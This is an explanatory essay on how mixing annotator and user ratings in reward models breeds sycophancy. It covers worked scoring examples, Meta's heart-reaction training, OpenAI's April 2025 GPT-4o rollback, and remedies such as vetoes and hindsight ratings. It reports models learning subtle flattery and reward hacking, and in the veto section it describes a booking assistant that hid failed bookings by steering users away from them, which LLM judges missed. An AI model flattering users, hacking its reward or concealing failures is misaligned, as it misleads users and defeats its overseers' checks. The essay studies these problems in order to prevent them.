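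For the man whose business plan leaves out rent, each reward model might score three possible answers out of 10. The honest answer tells him that the rent could sink the plan. The openly flattering one calls him a born entrepreneur. The subtly flattering one calls the rent a detail to settle later and praises his pricing in measured, specific terms.

| Answer | Annotator score | User score | Total at w = 0.2 | Total at w = 0.5 |
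|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Open flattery | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| Subtle flattery | 7.5 | 8 | 7.6 | 7.75 |

The honest answer's total is 7 − w and the open flattery's is 6 + 3w, so open flattery scores higher than the honest answer when w exceeds 0.25. Below that, annotators' dislike of gushing outweighs users' enjoyment of it. The subtle flattery's total is 7.5 + 0.5w, which is higher than the honest answer's at every weight, so once training produces such an answer, changing w cannot make the honest answer score highest.

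Adding the scores can still work better than using either group's scores alone. Suppose a fourth answer sounds expert but misunderstands the man's trade. Annotators give it 7.5, but the man notices the mistake and gives it 4. Annotators alone would choose this answer over the honest one, while users alone would choose the open flattery. The honest answer beats both in a narrow range, when w is between 0.2 and 0.25. If annotators gave the expert-sounding answer 8, the honest answer would beat it only when w was above a third, and no single weight would let the honest answer beat both that answer and the flattery.

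Combining feedback from paid raters and unaware users helps when one group catches a problem that the other misses, but not when both miss it. Open flattery is probably a problem that raters catch more easily than users, since raters get no pleasure from praise for a stranger. Both groups are most likely to miss validation that reads like analysis, convincing wrong answers, and failures that the model leaves out of its account of its work.

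A developer can't find the blind spots that raters and users share by checking whether the two scores agree. In a small study, Nie and colleagues found that their predictors of thumbs-up and of continued conversation correlated highly with a reward model trained on annotators' choices. The correlation could mean that both groups recognise good answers, reward the same faults, or do some of each.

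### Why harder training finds the shared weakness

Training can reward subtle flattery only after the model has produced it, which is more likely to happen in a longer run. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is subtly flattering at first. A developer who samples four answers to a single prompt has about a 0.04 per cent chance of seeing one. A run the size of Meta's training on hearts samples about five million answers. At the initial rate, about 500 of them would be subtly flattering, and each one that was rewarded would make more of them likely.

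How far the habit spreads depends on how hard the developer trains. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this with a standard formula for ideal training under a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is the training pressure, which rises as the developer relaxes the penalty. The next table applies the formula to the three answers at w = 0.2, for a model that starts out giving the honest answer 90 per cent of the time, the openly flattering answer 9 per cent and the subtly flattering answer 1 per cent.

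| Training pressure β | Honest | Open flattery | Subtle flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 90.4% | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 60.8% | 2.2% | 36.9% |
| 10 | 2.9% | under 0.1% | 97.0% |

Light training slightly reduces flattery overall, from 10 to 9.6 per cent, because open flattery falls faster than subtle flattery rises. A developer who tested the model at that point would conclude that mixing the scores had worked. Harder training then makes nearly every answer subtly flattering, even though the raters and the weight stay the same.

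The starting model's flattering answers receive a lower average reward than its honest ones, 6.7 against 6.8. Shapira and colleagues show that comparing these averages predicts the direction of change only when training is weak. Under strong training, a few rare answers with very high rewards can decide the outcome. They also predict mathematically that training will reduce sycophancy when the reward favours correcting the user, which fits Yang and colleagues' finding that preference training sometimes lowered it. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, the reward favoured agreeing with users' false beliefs on at least a substantial minority of prompts, and such gaps shifted behaviour in every set-up they tried.

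One proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from answers that endorse a false belief, just large enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. In the invented example at w = 0.2, a penalty of slightly more than 0.8 on the subtle flattery would make the honest answer score highest again. But a person or program would first have to recognise the subtle flattery, which neither group of raters did.

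#### Errors in the reward model itself

A reward model learns from a limited number of ratings, so it also makes mistakes that its raters wouldn't make, and training exploits those too. The result is called *reward over-optimisation*. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how, under too much optimisation pressure, the trained model's score keeps improving while its actual quality stalls and eventually gets worse. It lists padding and sycophantic agreement among the strategies that widen the gap between score and quality.

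Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much training a given set of ratings can support. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is a limit on how far the assistant may drift from its starting point, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

While K is smaller than log M, letting the assistant drift further brings real improvement. Once K exceeds log M, the ratings can support no further gain, and more drift risks over-optimisation. Because the limit set by the data depends on log M, extra ratings raise it slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only about 22 per cent.

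To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters to judge up to 300,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on those judgements, optimised against them, and checked the results with the large one. The law explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

These experiments used a model in place of the raters, so they concern only the gap between a reward model and the preferences it is supposed to predict. More ratings narrow that gap but don't correct an error that most raters share.

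Collecting fresh ratings during training may not help for long either. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports an experiment in which a reward model learned to predict an expert model's numerical scores. The model in training over-optimised against the reward model within 200 steps. Updating the reward model restored its agreement with the expert, but the over-optimisation recurred in every later round.

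Meta encountered over-optimisation in a live product. Nie and colleagues relied mainly on annotators' preferences to improve the company's AI characters. Before releasing a version, they measured how often a reward model rated its answers above the previous version's. On users' conversations, successful versions won 50 to 65 per cent of these comparisons, while version 12 won 70.7 per cent. On conversations from internal testing, version 12 won only 43.7 per cent.

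When real users tried version 12, the share who engaged hardly changed and the amount they engaged fell by 2.9 per cent. The characters had also begun to overuse emojis. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning and aim for 60 per cent. The scores for predicted thumbs-up and predicted continued conversation had risen from version 7 to version 12, so giving those predictions more weight would probably not have prevented the failure.

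Adding two reward models can reduce this sort of error, because models trained on different data are less likely to make the same chance mistake. Aouad and colleagues note that earlier researchers have reduced over-optimisation by combining several reward models. This works for mistakes that only one model makes, but not for a blind spot that both groups of raters share, because both models will have it.

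### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues added a reward based on users' heart reactions to two based on annotators' choices, helpfulness and safety. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed and varied the weight on hearts. They also published the weights they used, which developers seldom do.

| | No training on hearts | Light | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
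| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts from live users, relative change | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Rate of safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The weights add up to more than 1 in the two versions trained on hearts. A weight of 0.3 therefore gives hearts 23 per cent of the total, and helpfulness drops from 70 to 54 per cent although its weight is unchanged. These shares don't measure influence exactly, because the scores are on different scales. The original version's average helpfulness score was 1.53, while its average predicted chance of a heart was 0.022.

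Han and colleagues also departed from the simple formula by giving each reward its own set of prompts. On the prompts for hearts, only the heart classifier was used to choose among the four answers. The annotator-trained scores could not penalize a needless goodbye in those examples and could restrain the model only through its training on other prompts. The researchers suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer already scores well for helpfulness.

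Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4 per cent in the light version and 16 per cent in the heavy one. These percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between reward scores have a meaning. The heavy version's average score was 0.25 points lower than the original's, which by the Bradley–Terry formula implies that annotators would prefer the original's answer about 56 per cent of the time. For the light version, the figure is about 52 per cent. These losses are modest, though an average can hide larger ones on particular kinds of question.

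The heart classifier was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so training on it mostly changed the model's tone. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Nie and colleagues noticed a similar bias in the thumbs-up data from Meta's AI characters. Users often gave no reaction to an early clarifying question and a thumbs-up to the final answer, so a model that predicts thumbs-up learns to favor long answers over questions. This is a flaw in the data, because users may have been glad of the question even though they didn't react to it.

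Real users gave the heavily trained version more hearts, so the heart classifier was still predicting their behavior. The problem was that a response can get more hearts without being more helpful. Version 12 of the AI characters had a different problem, because its scores rose but users' engagement did not.

Here the two sources had different weaknesses, and the mixture behaved as the invented example would suggest. The annotator-trained score fell as the weight on hearts rose, so the researchers could see the downside of adding weight. They judged that the light version balanced the two signals well, with no visible reward hacking, and found that trying several weights limited reward hacking effectively. An answer that exploited both sources would have raised both scores and looked like progress. To find out what had changed, the team read samples by hand and ran a program that measures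 positive tone. They acknowledge that this approach is hard to scale and lacks nuance.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI had a more public failure with users' ratings when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's account of 2 May 2025, it had developed several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

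Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have helped tip the model towards sycophancy once engineers combined them. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and adds that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers. Meta's weights show how adding a new signal can weaken an older one without anyone deciding to reduce it.

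Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style.

OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good metrics. It launched the update because users in the test had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

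The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, and OpenAI says it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

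OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to the release process, improve its other evaluations and A/B tests, and give hands-on testing more weight.
- It would offer some updates to volunteers first, and would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

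A few days earlier, OpenAI had said in a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This change should help with tactics that people tire of, as Kirk and colleagues' participants tired of warmth. It would help less if OpenAI measured satisfaction by return visits, because people also return out of attachment.

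#### What the account leaves open

OpenAI does not say what its primary reward signal consisted of, so we cannot conclude that users' ratings overpowered annotators' ratings. The signal may have come from annotators, from models that graded answers against written principles, or from both, and it may have included users' choices.

The April update may have added one kind of user approval to another. The earlier statement describes thumbs ratings as one of the ways OpenAI already taught its models. According to a Wall Street Journal report, *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to training on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. The report adds that engineers kept relying on such signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model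 unsafe.

Other changes also contributed. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a general effect. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who wrote that the system message launched with the update had unintended effects on behaviour. OpenAI's account gives no weights and no results for versions with individual changes removed, so it can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs ratings.

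The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about these and later events. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the teams investigating the update found a single cause, too much weight given to exchanges that users liked. They also describe a more specific warning than OpenAI's account does. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users, and three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's account says its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion happened outside the formal tests, but a warning about sycophancy would have been harder to dismiss than a feeling that something was slightly off.

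Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI had trained a reward model on the thumbs ratings and that it was too easy to over-optimise. He argues that, given several rewards, training always optimises the simplest one. This would explain how a signal with a small weight can have a large effect. Suppose the user score has a weight w of 0.2 and the annotator score a weight of 0.8. If a few warm phrases add 3 points to the user score without lowering the annotator score, they raise the total by 0.6. If better research adds only half a point to the annotator score, it raises the total by 0.4. "Always" is too strong, since some gains are large enough to justify the difficulty. Lambert also had no access to OpenAI's training data, but his explanation fits the events.

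Lambert also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspects that sycophancy results from having the same person write the prompt and judge the answers, especially when that person is a user. ChatGPT users do both whenever they rate a reply with a thumbs up or down. If he is right, the effect of the mixture depends on how much of the feedback comes from people rating answers to their own prompts. Replacing some users with annotators would then change little if the annotators rated their own conversations, and more if they judged strangers' chats.

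#### Users who approved and users who complained

Product users helped get the update both released and withdrawn. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people in the A/B test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. After the launch, OpenAI's most vocal users complained right away. One of them jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

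The two responses may have come from different people. The test averaged over everyone who took part, but a few thousand annoyed people can fill social media with complaints even when most users are content. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report what share of users disliked the update, so most users may have liked it throughout.

The circumstances also differed. A person in the A/B test judged an answer to his own question while busy with something else, and he probably didn't know the model had changed. Someone scrolling through screenshots after the launch saw praise for other people's ideas. She could also see that ChatGPT was calling many people geniuses, which no single user could learn from his own chats. Many complainers, like the person with the cereal cafe, were deliberately testing the model.

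The "user score" in a weighted sum therefore reflects what users click while talking to the model, not what they say about it to each other. In this case, their public comments were better evidence of sycophancy than the measures OpenAI consulted before the launch, but such comments arrive only after a release and are hard to turn into a score.

#### What OpenAI has done since

Restoring the previous version only partly solved the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version, which OpenAI had just restored. The company kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions.

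In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. OpenAI continued to train on users' preferences. Its announcement of GPT-5 describes a router, a component that chooses which of several models should answer, and says the router learns continuously from when users switch models, how often they prefer particular responses, and measured correctness. The router therefore also combines users' approval with another signal. It has less room to exploit users than a chatbot does, because it can only choose between existing models, but it could still learn to send people to whichever model flatters them unless the measure of correctness counts against this.

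Some users found GPT-5 cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI then took people's preference for GPT-4o's warmth into account when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. User approval can therefore influence a model through the company's goals, regardless of how much weight approval has in the reward.

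Users of the newer models can also choose a tone, such as "friendly", and adjust the warmth and enthusiasm. Choosing a setting is more deliberate than tapping a heart, and the developer learns what the user wants without rewarding any particular answer. But OpenAI still has to decide which answers count as good for a user who has asked for warmth, and the ratings for that setting will come disproportionately from people who like being treated warmly.

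## Using one group to check the other

A developer can give annotators and users different jobs instead of adding their scores together. For example, annotators could rule out bad answers and users could choose among the rest, or users could report problems and annotators could decide what a better answer looks like. Either way, one group's enthusiasm for an answer can't simply outweigh the other group's objection to it, as it can in a weighted sum.

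### A veto for annotators

With a veto, the developer rejects every answer that the annotator-trained reward model scores below a floor, then trains the chatbot towards whichever remaining answer users like best. Suppose the floor is 6.5 for the three replies to the man whose business plan leaves out rent. Annotators gave the open flattery 6, so the veto removes it. The honest answer (7) and the subtle flattery (7.5) both pass, but users score the subtle flattery higher (8 to 6), so the developer trains the chatbot towards it. Moving the floor doesn't help, because any floor high enough to remove the subtle flattery also removes the honest answer.

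The veto works better than a weighted sum on the expert-sounding answer that got the man's trade wrong. That answer passes the floor, but the man gives it only 4, so it loses to the honest answer. It would still lose if annotators gave it 8, whereas no weighting would then put the honest answer ahead of both it and the open flattery. A veto therefore works well when each fault is visible to at least one group.

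However, annotators' ratings stop counting once an answer is above the floor. An answer rated 6.6 by annotators and 7 by users would narrowly lose to the honest answer in a weighted sum with w at 0.2 (6.68 to 6.8), but it would win under the veto. Training will tend to push annotators' ratings down towards the floor wherever users prefer the answers that annotators rate lower.

The floor is also hard to set because only differences between reward scores are meaningful. A floor of 6.5 could be lenient for one prompt and harsh for another. A developer could instead compare each new answer with the previous model's answer to the same prompt, and reject the new answer if annotators would probably like it much less.

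Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a helpfulness model accepts the reply. They expect the model to accept "bye" when a user is ready to leave but not when the chatbot repeats it every turn, though they have not tested this. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training an AI agent, reports success with a related method. The agent had been collecting rewards for particular behaviours while its answers got worse, and this stopped once those rewards depended on the answer being correct. But if the agent fails nearly every task, this condition blocks nearly every reward and leaves the agent little to learn from. An annotator floor that is too strict could cause the same problem on difficult questions.

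That gate also used a measure of correctness, whereas annotators give opinions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that hard constraints can remove an exploit more directly than penalties, but their guarantees cover only the quantity they control. A floor on the annotator score excludes answers that annotators would dislike, but a false answer that they would believe can still pass.

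### What happened when models held the veto

Williams and colleagues tested vetoes in their experiments with simulated users, whose ratings rewarded harmful answers. The vetoes came from a language model, GPT-4o-mini, and not from people. It read the conversations and removed harmful ones before they could serve as good examples in training. The researchers tried four versions:

- The judge received a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour by the assistant.
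- It received a set of written principles to apply.
- It rated harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded any conversation above 2.
- It followed the general instruction, but the researchers kept the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid.

The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the four was clearly the best. In the booking conversations, the assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to steer users away from booking. It might ask whether someone wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. This is harder to detect than a lie, because it sounds like ordinary advice and a user who drops the plan never learns that the booking tool had failed.

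In the booking and advice conversations, the judge missed much of the subtle steering, so many harmful examples stayed in the training data. This surprised the researchers, because they had shown the judge the failed booking attempt and told it that the user could not see the attempt and that hiding errors was deceptive.

The vetoes failed differently in the therapy and political conversations, where the judge removed most of the obviously harmful examples but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that passed. Perhaps each round of borderline examples moved the model slightly closer to overt harm, and discarding the conversations that went too far did nothing to move it back. Training against the rejected conversations should have helped, but it didn't clearly outperform the other methods.

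These results don't show how well human annotators would use a veto. An annotator who saw the error message might wonder why the assistant had suddenly brought up concerns about the weather, but one who saw only the chat would have little reason to object. In practice, a developer would probably train a reward model to apply the annotators' judgement, so a model would again decide what to veto.

Meta tried filtering data from real users. Han and colleagues found that their heart classifier sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because people rarely react warmly to them. Removing such examples with a small safety classifier helped only marginally. The team decided against heavy filtering and relied on the separate safety reward instead.

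### Mixing in annotators' data

Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety preference data from two public datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, to each round of training on users' feedback. They treated the preferred answers as good examples and the rejected ones as bad. Even when this data made up 75 per cent of the training mix, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

The added data improved the models' scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, but the models still encouraged harmful habits in the therapy conversations. A developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the data had made the models safer.

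The HH-RLHF data probably failed because it covered different conversations. A model can learn from annotators to refuse a request for a weapon and learn from users to encourage a lonely gambler, since neither lesson contradicts the other. HH-RLHF's annotators also slightly favoured agreement. Mixing in such data can protect good behaviour in situations annotators have judged, but it does little to prevent tactics aimed at particular users. It also reduces what the model can learn from users, since every added example makes their feedback a smaller part of the mix.

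To address the gap, annotators would need to judge the same answers that users are rewarding.

### Users report problems and annotators decide what is better

Users could help find those answers by reporting problems. When a user presses thumbs-down or complains, the developer sends the conversation to annotators, who compare several possible replies. Only the annotators' choices count toward the reward, so a user who enjoys flattery can't directly raise an answer's score. The annotators also learn things the prompt didn't show, such as that a program crashed or that the user had already tried the suggested repair.

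Meta did something similar in part of its training, using its helpfulness model to score answers to some prompts from real users. But users had not flagged those prompts as problems, and the researchers did not measure what the prompts contributed, so this doesn't test the whole design.

Its main weakness is that people don't report problems they haven't noticed. Sharma and colleagues looked at ratings of conversations in which Claude appeared to have actually disempowered someone. When users had acted against their own values, such as by sending a message Claude had drafted, the share of positive ratings was well below average. This is partly because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret.

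But users who had adopted false beliefs gave positive ratings more often than average. In one group of about 50 such cases, most people still held the belief, though it had cost some of them money or damaged their relationships. They had no reason to report a problem, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes.

A developer could look for these cases by also sending annotators a random sample of conversations, but that would be expensive. If a serious problem occurs in one conversation in 1,000, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten examples. It would also expose private chats to more annotators. A developer could find more cases for the same money by reviewing answers users liked unusually well, if it had an independent way to check their claims.

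### Asking for ratings after the outcome

A developer could also wait until users know whether an answer worked. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, explain why this should help. When someone rates advice immediately, the rating depends partly on what they expect to happen, and the advice itself may have created that expectation. In simplified form,

immediate rating ≈ Σ b(s | what the chatbot said) × U(s)

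hindsight rating ≈ Σ P(s) × U(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, U(s) is how well the user's decision turns out in that state, and b is the probability the user assigns to that state after the conversation. P is the probability of that state according to a source that the chatbot's answer doesn't affect. A convincing chatbot can raise the immediate rating by changing b, but it can't change P.

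Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If a chatbot falsely says that a certain television is suitable and leaves her 90 per cent sure of it, she expects a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but the actual value is −1. An honest chatbot tells her that none of the televisions is suitable, and she buys nothing. She would rate the lie above the honest answer immediately after the advice, but below it once she had turned the television on.

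Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models to advise customers in an imaginary shop. A larger language model played the customers, simulated the outcomes and compared the advice. When it rated the advice immediately, simulated satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. When it was shown the simulated outcome before rating, satisfaction and value rose together.

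The researchers then tested the finished models on 200 people. Each person received a requirement for a product, asked a chatbot about three options and decided whether to buy one. They rated the chatbot immediately and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Average result | Model trained on immediate ratings | Model trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, 1–5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
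| Rating after the outcome, 1–5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision, −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those could not have told the misleading model from the better one. This is strong evidence for waiting to collect ratings when users can check the result. But the study used only one kind of task, which had a clear right answer, and the people in it tested models already trained on simulated ratings rather than on real users' delayed ratings.

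Delayed ratings can expose a convincing wrong answer or a hidden failure, such as a booking that never went through. They are less useful when the chatbot talks someone out of acting. In the shop study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so a chatbot that discouraged a good purchase would have gone unpenalized, much like the booking assistant that discouraged travel. Often, no later outcome corrects flattery or false beliefs either. Training on hindsight lowered a sycophancy score only from 0.685 to 0.667, while training on immediate ratings raised it to 0.700.

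Waiting also has practical drawbacks. Few people rate answers now, and fewer would probably respond to a request a month later. Those who did might be the ones most attached to the product. Good advice also sometimes turns out badly by chance.

Simulating outcomes avoids the wait for real ones. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation give the chatbot no incentive to deceive, because they don't depend on what it told the user. But a simulation that consistently underestimates a risk would still teach the chatbot to underestimate it. The researchers acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for decisions with long and complicated consequences.

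### Giving annotators help

Another approach is to give annotators search results or an AI critic that points out possible errors. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Raters recruited online judged whether each sentence was accurate. They were right 75.1 per cent of the time on average, while an AI fact-checker was right 87.7 per cent.

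The AI fact-checker judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers treated the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. When its confidence was 62 per cent or lower, the majority verdict of several people was more accurate than the AI's. Sending only those 280 sentences, about one in seven, to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

The researchers then gave people different kinds of help with the difficult sentences. Search results with selected quotations raised average accuracy from 69.3 to 73.3 per cent. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people when the AI was right, but made them less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong. With only the search results and quotations, people improved when the AI was right and did no worse when it was wrong. Combining the AI's confident verdicts with the majority verdicts of people who had this evidence brought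 overall accuracy to 91.3 per cent.

When the researchers returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, the quotations no longer helped. The raters' unassisted accuracy had risen to 82.7 per cent, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. A developer would therefore have to keep testing its tools as its raters improved.

Tools like these are useful against invented statistics and errors stated with confidence. Because the raters checked one sentence at a time, this method would miss an answer that leaves out what a new boiler costs if every sentence in it is true. It would also miss flattery that contains no factual claim.

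Two AI systems arguing against each other might expose some omissions, since each has a reason to mention what the other leaves out. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on claims about little-known technologies in five experiments with a total of 507 people. About half the participants started with a false belief about the subject. In the main experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after people read a debate, whereas talking to a single AI adviser that argued for one answer made no detectable difference. Weighted voting by several people after a debate was 65.3 per cent accurate.

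Even after a debate, individuals did only slightly better than guessing between two options. Jain and colleagues found no benefit from showing raters two opposing AI arguments, but their arguments had only one round, compared with three in the newer study, and their raters could also search the web. Debate may matter more to people who have no other way to check a claim. Language models gained less consistently than people. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though that fall could be due to chance. A developer therefore can't assume that the benefit would remain if models replaced human judges.

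Giving annotators the same help can also make their mistakes more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four reviewers read the same AI critique of a research paper. They gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings prove very little, but they are consistent with the reviewers having anchored on the critique.

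### Whether expert review imposes the reviewers' taste

All of these designs except delayed ratings give trained raters more authority over what users receive, and users may reasonably object. Han and colleagues argue that standard training follows preferences defined by researchers, while real users have different goals, circumstances and values. A reviewer who dislikes chatty answers could veto the tone that makes a nervous beginner comfortable enough to ask another question. Meta's commercial interest in giving users what they like doesn't make the objection wrong.

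The research on empathy partly supports it. Crowdworkers were better than communication experts at predicting how supported people felt, so a developer that let the experts decide might end up with answers that experts admire but users find less comforting. Sharma and colleagues, who are more worried about users' approval, also warn that an AI can disempower users by substituting its own values for theirs, even with good intentions. The same would be true if the AI had learned those values from its annotators.

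But users may not get what they want if only their approval counts. The people who bought the wrong product in Liang and colleagues' study had initially rated the misleading chatbot about as highly as the better one. A reviewer who rejects a false product description is enforcing the customer's requirement, not the reviewer's taste. The objection is therefore much weaker when reviewers check facts or look for hidden failures than when they judge warmth, humour or how much comfort someone needs.

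A developer could limit the veto accordingly, publish the standards behind it, and let users choose among the answers that pass. It could also ask users later whether they agreed with particular vetoes. Flattery is hard to handle this way because whether a novel deserves praise is partly a matter of taste. A reviewer who removes the praise may be protecting the writer from false hope, or may just dislike the book.
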